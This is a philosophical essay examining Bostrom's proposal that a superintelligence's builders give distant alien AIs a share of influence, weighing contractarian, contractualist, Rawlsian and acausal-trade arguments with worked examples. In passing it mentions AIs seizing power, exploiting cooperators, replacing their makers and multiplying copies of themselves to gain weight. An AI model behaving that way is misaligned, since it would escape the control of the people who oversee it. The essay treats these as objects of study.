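# Contractarian reasons for giving other agents some influence over one's own AI

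## Bostrom's suggestion and the ideas it rests on

A civilisation that builds a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than its makers at almost every intellectual task, has to decide what the AI will try to achieve. The civilisation may get only one attempt. The AI could come to control a large region of space, and its initial goals would then shape most of what happens there. Other civilisations may face the same decision. If the universe is large enough, some have already built their own AIs, most of them too far away for either side ever to send the other a signal.

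In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) suggested that builders in this situation might have reason to give those distant AIs some influence over their own AI. The suggestion takes up two sentences of a sixteen-page paper. He gave two reasons for it, that sharing influence might be a nice thing to do and that it might make other civilisations more likely to share in turn. A share of influence is the weight that an AI's goals give to what agents other than its builders want. The recipients are the agents, actual or merely possible, who get such a share.

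### Goals, and why they are hard to write down

Theorists usually describe an AI's goals by a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The AI picks the action with the highest expected number, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the AI thinks each one is. An AI whose utility function counts paperclips prefers a universe with a trillion paperclips and no people to a universe full of people with one paperclip fewer. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, whatever their original design. An AI need not store these numbers, though. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out on a mailing list that the original mathematics deduced an agent's wants from its decisions. If the decisions obey certain axioms of consistency,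 some utility function summarises them.

Bostrom illustrates the difficulty of choosing a good utility function with the goal of calculating as many digits of π as possible. Programmers could install that goal fairly easily, but a superintelligence that pursued it would probably not be safe, because it would have no use for people and planets except as computing material. Goals that sound kinder can fail too. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI that learns to make humans smile, but whose resulting utility function would be satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Part of the trouble is that early systems have not yet learned the concepts their designers would need to state what they want, which Shulman calls a "bootstrap problem" in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*.

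Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for what the AI should aim at instead. It starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. If Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A does not help him. Under CEV, the AI would work out what humans would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example that nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would include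 the AI preventing them from being turned into paperclips, but might not agree on pizza toppings, so the AI would leave the toppings alone. The same entry calls CEV far too challenging a goal for anyone's first attempt at such an AI.

### Trade without contact

The strategic half of Bostrom's suggestion needs some way for two civilisations to trade without ever meeting. The usual candidate is acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other will do.

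LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, a wiki entry on a forum about rationality and AI, gives a toy example with two AIs. One has a goal that mostly takes time, the other has a goal that mostly takes space, and each may be in a region with plenty of either. To illustrate the gain with invented numbers, suppose that the two kinds of region are equally likely, and that a goal scores 10 when an AI pursues it in a region that suits it and 1 in a region that does not. An AI that pursues only its own goal then averages 5.5. If both AIs instead serve whichever goal suits their region, the AI whose goal takes time gives up a score of 1 whenever it is in a region with plenty of space. In return, the other AI scores 10 for that goal whenever it is in a region with plenty of time, which happens in half of cases. The first AI's average rises to 10.

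Neither AI needs proof that the other exists. If *p* is the chance that the other exists and keeps to the rule, each AI gets 5 + 5*p* on average by following the rule, which is more than 5.5 when *p* is greater than one in ten.

According to LessWrong, neither AI would gain by accepting the benefit and backing out of its own side at the last moment, because a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this and withheld its own favour. This argument depends heavily on prediction, which is easy in the toy case because each AI knows exactly what the other wants. The entry concedes that when goals are complicated, an agent might be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading. It could still spread its favours over many possible partners in proportion to their probability.

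How much a civilisation loses by giving away part of its resources depends on what it values. Bostrom describes parts of human values as highly resource-satiable, meaning that a small part of the available resources nearly satisfies them. He cites Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, for the idea. Suppose humanity's AI commands a hundred billion galaxies, the figure Bostrom uses for illustration, and that people mostly want a long and good life for themselves and those they love. One galaxy would probably be ample, so if the AI gave away a billion galaxies, one per cent of the total, these people would hardly notice. A hedonistic utilitarian would notice, because on that theory one more happy mind adds the same value whether ten others exist or ten billion, so one per cent fewer galaxies means roughly one per cent less value.

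### The Hail Mary approach

Bostrom wrote the paper for a gloomier purpose than sharing influence. Its title refers to the Hail Mary of American football, a long pass thrown in desperation when time is running out. He saw two ways to work on giving an AI good goals. One is to widen the range of goals that programmers know how to install until it includes something like CEV. The other, which includes the Hail Mary approach, is to look for simpler goals that are less ideal but have some chance of an acceptable result.

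The simpler goal is to follow the lead of other AIs that may exist elsewhere. If humanity tries to install CEV and fails, it may end up with a paperclip maximiser, and everything within that machine's reach goes to waste. Other civilisations may have done better, and some of their AIs may have values close enough to human ones to want good things for humans. In one early version, humanity's AI would predict, without sending anything, how an alien AI would respond to a message that described the situation on Earth and requested the code of a program to run there. The version introduced in 2014 relies on acausal trade. It gives humanity's AI a porous value, a goal that covers many places and takes few resources to satisfy in each, so that distant AIs can trade for influence over humanity's AI while giving up little themselves.

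Bostrom calls the approach "a second-best", for use if nobody works out how to implement CEV in time. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford announced the paper as a draft and described its aim similarly, saying that a creative use of acausal trade might improve the odds of an acceptable outcome if people aren't confident of a good one when the time comes. The approach is always meant to benefit humans, and it gives the distant AIs influence because they might use it kindly.

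### The contractarian passage

Bostrom lists three reasons for looking into porous values, and two of them fit this rescue plan. A local AI could help residents whom distant AIs know nothing about. It is also useful to have several versions of the Hail Mary, since nobody knows which will be feasible. His first reason, under the heading "Contractarian considerations", has little to do with rescue. He writes that there may be some contractarian ground for giving other AIs a degree of influence, because "this might be a nice thing to do for its own sake". He also hopes that some of the other civilisations would do the same, and suggests that humanity might make this more likely by cooperating.

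The passage contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The moral claim is that sharing is good in itself, even if no other civilisation ever reciprocates. The strategic claim is that sharing raises the chance that others share, which would matter even to a builder who cared nothing for distant AIs, provided that it stood to gain from what they gave. The strategic claim requires humanity's decision to affect the probability that others share. If they will share whatever humanity does, humanity can enjoy the benefit and keep everything it has. Civilisations that cannot exchange signals cannot influence each other by setting an example or earning a reputation, so the effect has to come from prediction or from a similarity in how the two sides reason.

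The word "contractarian" suits the strategic claim better than the moral one. Moral philosophers generally call a theory contractarian if it grounds moral rules in what self-interested agents would gain by agreeing to them, and contractualist if it grounds them in what agents could justify to one another as equals. The moral claim is about what is worth doing for its own sake, so it does not depend on a bargain. It reads more naturally as contractualist, since a civilisation that kept a whole region to itself might be unable to justify this to the others. Bostrom does not draw the distinction. He writes "contractarian" in the passage and "contractualist" on the following page, apparently about the same reasons.

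He also commits himself to very little. The two sentences contain a "may", three "mights" and a "perhaps", and near the end of the paper he calls these ideas "vaguely contractualist considerations". He still uses them there. He has argued that people with resource-satiable values can mix other goals into their AI without giving up much. When values are not satiable, every concession loses something, but he names the contractualist considerations as one reason why a weaker case for mixing might remain.

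He is just as cautious about whether a separate share is needed at all. He considers the objection that an AI that implemented humanity's CEV would already hand over whatever control is worth handing over. He replies that this "may indeed be correct", although it is perhaps not entirely clear that CEV would fully satisfy the contractualist reasons. The paper does not develop this doubt.

### The recipients

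The two sentences refer only to other AIs "that might exist out there". In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a later draft on a related theme, Bostrom (2024) says more about how likely they are to exist. If the universe is flat or open, homogeneous and simply connected, it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations, infinitely many of them extremely advanced. Some theories of cosmic inflation also predict vastly many other universes. But he thinks it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that anyone else exists within the observable universe. On these estimates, the recipients most likely to exist are ones humanity could never reach.

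It also matters that they are AIs, because a distant AI may faithfully serve the beings who built it or may have ended up with goals that horrified them. Bostrom noted this problem for the message version of the Hail Mary, where the alien AI might reply with a program that carries out either its makers' extrapolated volition or its own. A share meant for a distant people could therefore go to a machine that replaced them.

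Humanity may be unsure whether a certain sort of AI exists, or it may be sure that the AI does not exist while accepting that it could have. These cases call for different treatment, and Bostrom's wording covers only the first. The opening post of a forum series also called *Acausal trade* models the first case with agents in separate rooms, each of whom exists only with some probability and can act only in its own room. The post deliberately leaves out the second case, assuming that nobody owes anything to goals they might have had if things had gone differently. According to the post, dropping this assumption could radically change the nature of the trade.

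### Influence and concern for welfare

Giving an agent influence is different from caring about its welfare. It means letting the agent's wishes help decide what happens, including wishes that have nothing to do with its own life. In one example from Bostrom's 2024 draft, a traveller shares a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who have all asked to keep the window open. The traveller is strong enough to shut it but may still have moral reason to respect their request, and that reason does not depend on whether night air is good for them.

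Giving a distant AI influence can require actions that concern for its welfare does not. Suppose an AI has no experiences and its goal is for barren planets everywhere to stay as they are. Nothing can go well or badly for it, so concern for welfare gives humanity no reason to do anything on its behalf. But if it has a share of influence, humanity's AI leaves alone some barren planets that it would otherwise have used.

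Humanity can help those beyond its reach only by arranging its own region in ways they would like, since it cannot feed or heal them. So a share is worth something only to recipients who care about places other than their own. Bostrom thinks that powerful civilisations may well care about such places, and may have preferences about how individuals there fare and what they choose.

A being can also deserve kindness but make an alarming ruler. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, observes that writers on AI risk tend to see more and more agents, including humans, as unfit to be trusted with optimising the universe by their own values. Someone could accept this judgement about influence and still want all those agents to live well. Arbital's entry on CEV applies the distinction between welfare and influence to mammals. It warns that even if people ought to care about animals' welfare, the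 animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. They could outvote the humans and choose a world in which the animals now alive become god-emperors and rule over other animals that suffer.

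## The moral argument for sharing with agents we may never meet

Bostrom claims that it might be morally good to give distant agents some influence even if they never give us any in return, but he offers no argument for this. He labels the claim both "contractarian" and "contractualist", terms from two traditions that disagree about what we owe to agents who can do nothing for us.

### Two kinds of contract

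The contractarian tradition goes back to Thomas Hobbes. It holds that people are mostly self-interested, that others can hurt them, and that they do better by cooperating than by fighting, so each has reason to accept rules that bind everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* treats David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) as the most complete modern version. Gauthier describes morality as the result of a bargain. Each party enters the bargain with whatever it has gained without making anyone else worse off. A party's concession is how far the terms leave it short of its ideal outcome, and rational parties settle on the terms that make the largest concession as small as possible.

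Contractualists start from the equal moral status of persons. The best-known modern versions come from the American philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Rawls's parties choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it, while Scanlon's know who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong under Scanlon's test if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. Whether an objection is reasonable depends on how the burdens compare. If a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden someone else more, I should withdraw my objection. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints do not together outweigh one serious one.

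A contractarian would leave a distant civilisation out of the contract if it would never do anything for humanity, whatever humanity did. A contractualist would still ask whether humans could justify their conduct to it, even though it can't reciprocate. If the civilisation would reciprocate, a contractarian could include it, but only because sharing would benefit humanity, which is Bostrom's strategic claim. Gauthier's idea that rational agents would become disposed to keep bargains with others who share that disposition also belongs with the strategic claim. The moral claim therefore has to rest on contractualism or on a moral view that doesn't involve a contract.

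Scanlon has become less sure of his theory. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he still calls the idea that morality centres on whether we can justify our actions to others appealing, but writes that developing a specific moral theory from it may well have been a mistake. An argument for sharing that depends on the exact wording of his test is therefore weaker than one that needs only the broad idea.

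### The argument in steps

A contractualist could argue for sharing from three premises:

1. Distant agents have claims on us, so we owe them some justification for what we do with the region we control.
2. They could reasonably reject a principle that lets a civilisation use everything it can reach for its own values alone.
3. A share of influence answers their complaint, and nothing less does.

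If all of these are true, a builder that gives no share wrongs somebody, even if its victim never finds out.

### Parties who can neither help nor harm each other

Rawls, following David Hume, held that rules of justice are possible and necessary only when resources are moderately scarce, people pursue their own interests, and each of them can gain from cooperation. He called these conditions the circumstances of justice. Without any prospect of mutual gain, nobody has a self-interested reason to accept limits on what they do.

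Philosophers already debate a case in which these conditions fail. People alive today can greatly affect later generations, who can do nothing to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism, contractarianism implies that we have no obligations to future people with whom we cannot interact. The conditions fail even more fully between us and distant civilisations, since neither side can affect the other and we do not compete for the same galaxies.

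Take again the AI that wants barren planets left alone, but suppose that humans care what happens to animals on planets it controls. Each side can satisfy or frustrate the other's wishes, though neither will ever see the result, and both would do better if both made concessions. This looks like a weak version of the circumstances of justice. But self-interested parties would concede only as part of a trade, so the contractarian case again depends on acausal trade working.

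Contractualists don't need any of this. Someone who builds a power plant that will leak radiation in two hundred years can ask whether the people it poisons could reasonably object, even though they can't bargain with the builder. Distance in space seems no better a reason to dismiss a claim than distance in time. But the radiation will reach its victims, whereas nothing humanity does will reach a civilisation beyond the range of any signal. So contractualists can count distant agents among those to whom we owe justification, but they still have to identify what we would need to justify to them.

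### Agents who may not exist

A demolition crew has to check a building for people even if it is probably empty. The chance that nobody is there lowers the expected harm of not checking, but a person inside would have as strong a claim as anyone else. Similarly, humanity does not know whether distant civilisations exist, but they would have ordinary moral claims if they did.

Contractualists disagree about how to count such chances. Some judge a principle by how things turn out for actual people, and others by the prospects each person faces beforehand. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* favours actual outcomes, but most contractualists, including Scanlon, now prefer prospects or a mixture of the two. A builder who relied on prospects might argue that each imaginable alien has very little to complain about because it probably doesn't exist.

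A case by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz shows why a builder would be wrong to dismiss aliens one at a time because each is unlikely to exist. A hundred people are working in a field with one unexploded mine. An outsider can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia if she does. If she refuses, one worker will certainly suffer an injury ten times worse. Each worker has only a 1% chance of being the one injured, so on prospects alone, no single worker's complaint is as strong as hers. Yet she plainly ought to disarm the mine, because someone will certainly be hurt if she doesn't. Likewise, in a large enough universe, it may be almost certain that some of the aliens exist, even if any particular one is unlikely to.

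This argument is harder to extend to an agent that never exists anywhere. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined Mary, who can have a child in winter, with serious ailments but a life worth living, or wait and have a different, healthy child in summer. She doesn't wait, because waiting would be slightly inconvenient. She seems to act wrongly, but it is hard to say who could reject a principle that allows her choice, since the winter child would otherwise not have existed and the summer child never exists. Parfit accepted that we can't appeal to the personal reasons of people who never exist, but proposed that people who do exist may object on impartial grounds, out of concern for the well-being of whoever will live. His proposal doesn't help a merely possible AI that wants influence here, since the AI itself still has no complaint.

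Giving claims to merely possible agents would also have strange results. For every possible agent that wants more paperclips, another wants fewer, and a builder who weighed both equally would do nothing for either. Carlsmith thinks possible people are one case where pure preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, fails. The moral argument therefore covers agents that may exist, but probably not those that merely could have existed. In an infinite universe, this may exclude few kinds of agent, since any kind with some fixed chance of arising in each region would almost certainly arise somewhere.

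### Minds with alien aims

Suppose one of the distant agents is a paperclip maximiser. Contractualists base moral status on the capacity to assess reasons and justifications, which doesn't depend on species and may not depend on feelings. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser can follow any argument that a human can, so it might seem to qualify easily.

But reasonable rejection takes more than intelligence. A reasonable party withdraws its objection when it sees that someone else would bear a greater burden. The maximiser would keep objecting to any principle that led to fewer paperclips, no matter how great the burden on others.

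One response is to treat a paperclip maximizer like a thoroughly selfish person, who still has some claims despite ignoring everyone else's. We would then ask which objections it could reasonably make, regardless of what it would actually say. It could hardly demand half a galaxy, but it might fairly object to getting nothing when humanity could give it a warehouse of paperclips with almost no sacrifice.

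Another response is to place the maximiser outside the theory, as Scanlon does with animals. His account covers only what persons owe one another and allows for other kinds of moral reasons. He also suggests that a trustee might object on an animal's behalf. A dog's trustee can point to its pain, but if the maximiser has no experiences, its trustee could point only to its desire for paperclips, and whether that desire matters morally is the question in dispute.

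Carlsmith is more willing than most to respect an agent that might not be conscious. He doubts that current concepts of consciousness can support the moral importance people place on them, and imagines aliens who dismiss humans because human brains lack some feature the aliens prize. He tentatively suggests considering instead how sophisticated an agent is and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. Paradiddle, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, replied that it is hard to understand how something without any conscious experience could have moral standing. If Paradiddle is right, a builder can't know which distant AIs it owes anything to without knowing which are conscious, and it can't inspect any of them.

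### What a distant agent could object to

Even a distant agent with full moral standing needs a ground for complaint. The obvious one is that humanity's region would contain the wrong things by the agent's standards, perhaps too few paperclips or too little beauty. Scanlon's theory seems to rule this out, because it does not allow objections that appeal to the impersonal goodness or badness of outcomes, and a complaint about the contents of a region the agent will never visit seems to be one. This is a problem for the argument, because the agents who could use a share are those who care about places other than their own, and theirs may be the complaints that the theory excludes.

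Parfit's amendment would allow some of these agents to object on impartial grounds, provided their concern is for the well-being of individuals. A civilisation that cared about suffering everywhere could object if humanity's AI filled its own region with miserable minds. An AI that wanted barren planets left alone would still have no valid objection.

The contractualist can also look for a personal reason to reject a principle that is unrelated to welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may reasonably reject a principle that assigns burdens by race, even if a random draw would have given them the same burden, because the principle fails to respect them as a person. A distant agent might similarly object to a rule that lets whoever reaches a place first ignore everyone else's wishes about it, because the rule treats the agent's wishes as if they were nobody's.

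The builder can fairly reply that the rule exempts no one, since every civilisation may keep what it can reach. Contractualists make a similar argument to justify air travel to Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from it but lives under a flight path and bears some risk from falling debris. They say he benefits from a broader principle that leaves people free to pursue their own goals. Likewise, a civilisation that dislikes what humans do in their region gains from a rule that leaves it alone in its own.

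Carlsmith's discussion of boundaries supports the builder up to a point. He calls preferences about what other people do in their own space "meddling preferences", and liberal societies give these little weight when nobody is getting hurt. If humanity's region counts as its own space, an AI's wish that the planets there be left alone is a meddling preference. But Carlsmith also writes that distant galaxies are not in any meaningful sense "ours". Humans have never been to them and have done nothing to earn them. The liberal case for leaving people alone in their homes is much weaker when applied to a billion empty galaxies that humans claim only because they can reach them.

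The strongest complaint against the rule of keeping everything comes from civilisations that control nothing, because they died out early or lost their planet to a badly built AI. They get no benefit from the freedom to run their own region. If what they want takes few resources and humanity's values are resource-satiable, the rule burdens them more than sharing would burden humanity, so their complaint is the stronger one on Scanlon's comparison of burdens. It fails if sharing would be a heavy burden. There may be infinitely many such civilisations, but that doesn't strengthen their case, since their complaints can't be added together. It is therefore plausible that a distant agent could reasonably reject the rule in favour of a small share, but the case for a large share is weak.

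### Why influence, and not restraint or aid

Owing someone a justification does not usually mean owing them a say in the decision. A factory owner's duty not to poison the neighbours does not require giving them seats on the board. Someone could accept that distant agents have a complaint and still think that restraint or help would address their complaint without giving them influence over one's AI.

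We cannot aid distant civilisations directly, but we can refrain from doing things they would object to, and for some complaints that is the right response. Carlsmith's liberal would stop a man from torturing someone in his own living room, for the victim's sake. Likewise, humanity should not have its AI create suffering minds, whether or not distant civilisations would object. Giving those civilisations a share of influence over the AI would be an indirect way to prevent the suffering, and an unreliable one, because some of them might like it.

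Influence has a clearer role when the complaint is that nobody took the agent's wishes into account. Humans can't list the wishes of distant agents in advance, so they can't write a fixed set of prohibitions that covers them. They could instead tell the AI to work out what these agents want and give those wishes some weight, though the AI could still override them nearly always. But it might be enough for the builders to think hard about what distant agents could reasonably want and act on their conclusions, without giving the agents' actual goals any formal weight. The premise that nothing less than influence would do is therefore the weakest of the three. Giving agents a share of influence is one good way to answer a complaint about being ignored, but contractualism doesn't seem to require it.

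### Civilisations behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls's method supports sharing more directly. He asks what principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil hides the parties' personal characteristics, historical circumstances and conceptions of the good, but leaves them general facts about psychology, economics and the sciences. Since each party might turn out to be anyone, self-interest gives them a reason to consider how the principles would affect each person.

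Now suppose the parties represent civilisations. They know that some civilisations will control vast regions and that others will die out with nothing, but they don't know which kind theirs will be. They must choose between a rule that lets each survivor keep everything it controls and one that requires each survivor to use a small share to fulfil the wishes of the rest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a survivor scores 100 if it keeps everything and 99 if it shares, because its values are nearly satisfied either way. An extinct civilisation scores 0 if nobody shares and 20 if survivors do, because its main wish, that beings of roughly its kind should live somewhere, takes few resources to grant. If *q* is the chance of being a survivor, a party's average score is 100*q* if survivors keep everything and 99*q* + 20(1 − *q*) if they share. Sharing is better whenever *q* is below 20/21, or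 about 95%. A party that cared only about the worst possible outcome would choose sharing at any value of *q* below one.

The result depends on satiable values. If every civilisation's score rises in proportion to its resources, and all are equally easy to satisfy, the others gain exactly what the survivors give up. With equal numbers of surviving and extinct civilisations, survivors that gave away one unit would average 99 and the extinct would average 1, so a party's expected score would be 50 whether or not survivors share. Only risk aversion, or a use of resources that satisfies several parties at once, would then favour sharing.

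The argument also depends on what the veil hides. Rawls's parties know that they have fundamental interests in exercising their moral powers. They don't have to consider that they might be paperclip maximisers, so the method as he designed it supports sharing only among civilisations of roughly moral beings. A thicker veil could hide these moral interests too, but then each party would have to provide for the chance of being a sadist, and it isn't clear that the rules they chose would be moral.

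Another problem is that Rawls meant his contract for the basic framework of a liberal society. Civilisations that can never interact share no society and have no joint product to divide. A strict follower of Rawls could say that the circumstances of justice are missing, so the veil of ignorance does not apply. Using it anyway treats it as a general test of fairness, which is a natural extension but needs its own defence. With that defence, the veil is a better argument for sharing than Scanlon's test, because the parties choose a rule about influence directly and nobody first has to prove a complaint.

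### Niceness without a contract

Sharing influence with other agents may simply be a nice thing to do. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that niceness includes responding directly to what other agents want. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, although other reasons may outweigh it. He would help agents with different values on their own terms when doing so takes little sacrifice, and he thinks humans should try to be the sort of agents that aliens would not fear creating.

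Carlsmith asks readers to imagine a sect of humans whose main wish is to spend their own money on paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, and a liberal society would leave them alone. He then supposes that they grow rich through honest trade, until most of the future's resources are going into paperclips while everyone else keeps a secure and ample backyard. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but quite unlike a massacre and closer to one country beating another to uninhabited land.

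Yudkowsky wanted the builders of a superintelligence to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity and not just their own, partly out of fairness and partly so as not to be jerks. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons should extend to AIs with moral standing, if such AIs already share the world with humans when the builders decide whose wishes to include. In his view, excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice. If they were excluded because their values would make the future worse by human lights, the same reason would apply equally to many humans and, taken to its extreme, would leave the programmers ruling alone.

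His case is about AIs that share a world with us, and it is somewhat weaker for distant agents. AIs on Earth have a strong claim to a say in whatever the programmers set up because they would have to live under it, while a civilisation in another part of the universe would not. But the idea that another agent's wishes count for something isn't obviously limited by distance, and neither is his suggestion about agents who would have made good partners in other circumstances. These ideas support giving distant agents a little weight, much as a traveller might clean up a campsite for people he will never meet, though they don't specify how much.

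In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that humanity should keep its options open. If our descendants study moral philosophy for millions of years and discover what is right, it would be a catastrophe to have given away most of the universe by then, whereas they can always hand over power later. Dai was objecting to sharing power with AIs, but the objection is stronger for distant agents. Carlsmith replied that the programmers could use the same argument to empower only themselves, trusting their own extrapolated wishes to include everyone else if that turned out to be right.

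Dai saw two differences between sharing with the rest of humanity and sharing with a distant civilisation. Programmers who refused to share with other people would provoke conflict with those who didn't trust them, and small groups have a poor record of solving morality by themselves, whereas humanity as a whole has made progress. A distant civilisation can't start a fight over its exclusion, and humanity can't consult it. Waiting would also do it little harm if its wishes about our region can be granted just as well in a million years as now. On moral grounds alone, then, a builder could reasonably leave the question to wiser successors, as long as the builder made sure they would be free to share.

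Other commenters worried about tolerance that isn't returned. Seth Herd pointed out that a tolerant civilisation may not be able to tell whether others will turn on it once they have the power. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the usefulness of cooperation may be temporary, since an AI that wants allies can make more copies of itself. Distance removes most of the danger, because an agent that can never reach us cannot exploit our kindness to attack us, though it can still waste what we give it. A commenter called tailcalled pointed out that someone could mass-produce the smallest entity that qualifies for respect and so multiply their own claims, a problem that distance does not solve. Bostrom had a similar worry about alien AIs that spawn copies to be given more weight, and wanted a filter that counts only AIs of independent origin.

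### The view that inclusion follows power

Some people who write about CEV think that all of this confuses morality with game theory. On their view, the builders of a superintelligence should count the wishes of all living humans because humans can help the project, obstruct it or fight over it, and giving each an equal vote is the simplest arrangement that might prevent a fight. Moral concern then enters through people's extrapolated wishes, which will reflect any care they have for animals. Arbital's entry on CEV makes the related point that nonhuman mammals are not sponsoring the project and won't get angry if it seems unfair.

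Under a contractarian approach to AI, nobody has to coordinate with distant civilisations unless acausal trade gives them something to offer. Without that, they get only what humans happen to want for them. An advantage of this view is that it explains why builders would keep to the arrangement, whereas contractualists have to rely on the builders' conscience.

Bargaining explains the equal vote less well. Real bargains reflect the parties' power, and a bargain over a superintelligence would probably favour heads of state and AI company staff over farmers in Malawi. Defenders reply that equality is a natural point for everyone to settle on, and that haggling over anything more complicated risks the very conflict they want to avoid. That may be true, but it makes the farmers' votes depend on a prediction about how powerful people negotiate. Many who support an equal vote would presumably still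 support it if the prediction were wrong, and they would then need a moral reason.

Contractarianism in general faces the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a serious problem for contractarians, who must consider it irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals because doing so brings no mutual advantage. One attempted solution gives the powerless standing through other people's agreements. Bob agrees to cooperate with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko, who gains a standing he could never have negotiated himself. Distant civilisations could gain a share in the same way if enough of the people whose cooperation the builders needed made it a condition. Their position would be as insecure as Rosko's, because it would last only as long as somebody with bargaining power cared about them.

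## How giving a share could make others likelier to give one

Bostrom's strategic claim gives a builder a reason to share only if other civilisations' choices depend in some way on the builder's own. Let *c* be what a civilisation loses by giving a share, and *b* what it gains when others give it one, each measured by that civilisation's own values. If *b* is larger than *c*, every civilisation does better when all of them share than when none do. But each does best if the others share while it keeps everything. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a civilisation that treats the others' choices as fixed will keep everything.

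The choices might depend on each other in four main ways. Recipients might see the gift and respond to it. They might predict it without seeing it. They might reason so much like the builder that both sides tend to reach the same decision. Or both sides might follow the policy they would have chosen before knowing which of them would have anything to give.

### Recipients who see the gift

Neighbours who do each other favours every year can easily keep cooperating, because each can stop as soon as the other does. Suppose a favour costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver, and the chance of another year is always *d*. A neighbour who always returns favours gains *b* − *c* a year for an average of 1/(1 − *d*) years, while one who accepts a favour and never returns it gains *b* once. Returning favours is better if *d* is greater than *c*/*b*. If a favour is worth ten times what it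 costs, any chance of another year above one in ten is enough.

Humans and AIs on Earth could give each other some influence. Carlsmith argued on moral grounds for giving a say to AIs that share a world with us, but humans also have a self-interested reason to do so. An AI that already has some power has less to gain by seizing more, and an AI that can own property and make contracts would lose future trade if it attacked. Humans could see whether the AIs kept their side of the arrangement and stop trading with them if they didn't.

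This works only if each side can observe what the other does, can respond to it, and expects further dealings. Civilisations that can never exchange a signal meet none of these conditions. A few might expand until their regions touch, and their AIs could then investigate how the other side had behaved. But recipients beyond humanity's reach would never see that they had been given a share, so it couldn't prompt them to give anything back.

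### Recipients who predict the gift

Gauthier tried to show that cooperation can be rational even between people who meet only once. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves it best in each case, so it exploits anyone who cooperates. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it takes to be constrained maximisers too, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because it brings the highest payoff anyone can practically attain in dealings with others who have it. Second, once people have the disposition, it is rational for them to act on it.

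Whether the disposition benefits someone who has it depends on how well people can tell who else has it. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual refusal 1/3, and being exploited 0. Let *r* be the fraction of the population who are constrained maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and is exploited.

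Anyone who neither cooperates nor exploits gets 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 if it meets one of its own kind and they recognise each other, which has probability *rp*. It loses 1/3 if it trusts a straightforward maximiser, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Its average is therefore 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3. A straightforward maximiser gains another 2/3 whenever it fools a constrained one, so its average is 1/3 + 2*rq*/3. The constrained disposition does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to

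*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, *p* must be more than three times *q* for them to do better on average than straightforward maximisers. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximisers average 0.45 and straightforward maximisers 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.4, the constrained average falls to 0.42 and the straightforward average rises to 0.47. The condition is much harder to meet when constrained maximisers are rare. If only one person in ten is constrained, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*.

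The formula treats *r* as a fixed fact about the population. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's case may therefore work only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition for strategic reasons, *r* depends on what they choose, and they face the same calculation. Distant civilisations are in this position because they too are deciding what kind of AI to build.

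Gauthier's example relies on reading people's characters, but civilisations would have to rely on prediction instead. Suppose that a distant AI gives humanity a share only if it predicts that humanity would give one, and that its predictions are right with probability *a*. If humanity gives, it gives up *c* and has probability *a* of receiving *b*. If it doesn't give, it gives up nothing and has probability 1 − *a* of receiving *b*, because the distant AI might wrongly predict that it would give. Giving is better if *b*(2*a* − 1) is greater than *c*. When *b* is ten times *c*, the distant AI needs to be right more than 55% of the time.

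Humans could hardly predict an alien superintelligence even that well. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) thinks that trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AIs. Humanity's part would then be to build an AI that can trade this way, giving a share to the distant AIs it predicts would give one in return.

### Why intelligence does not imply generosity

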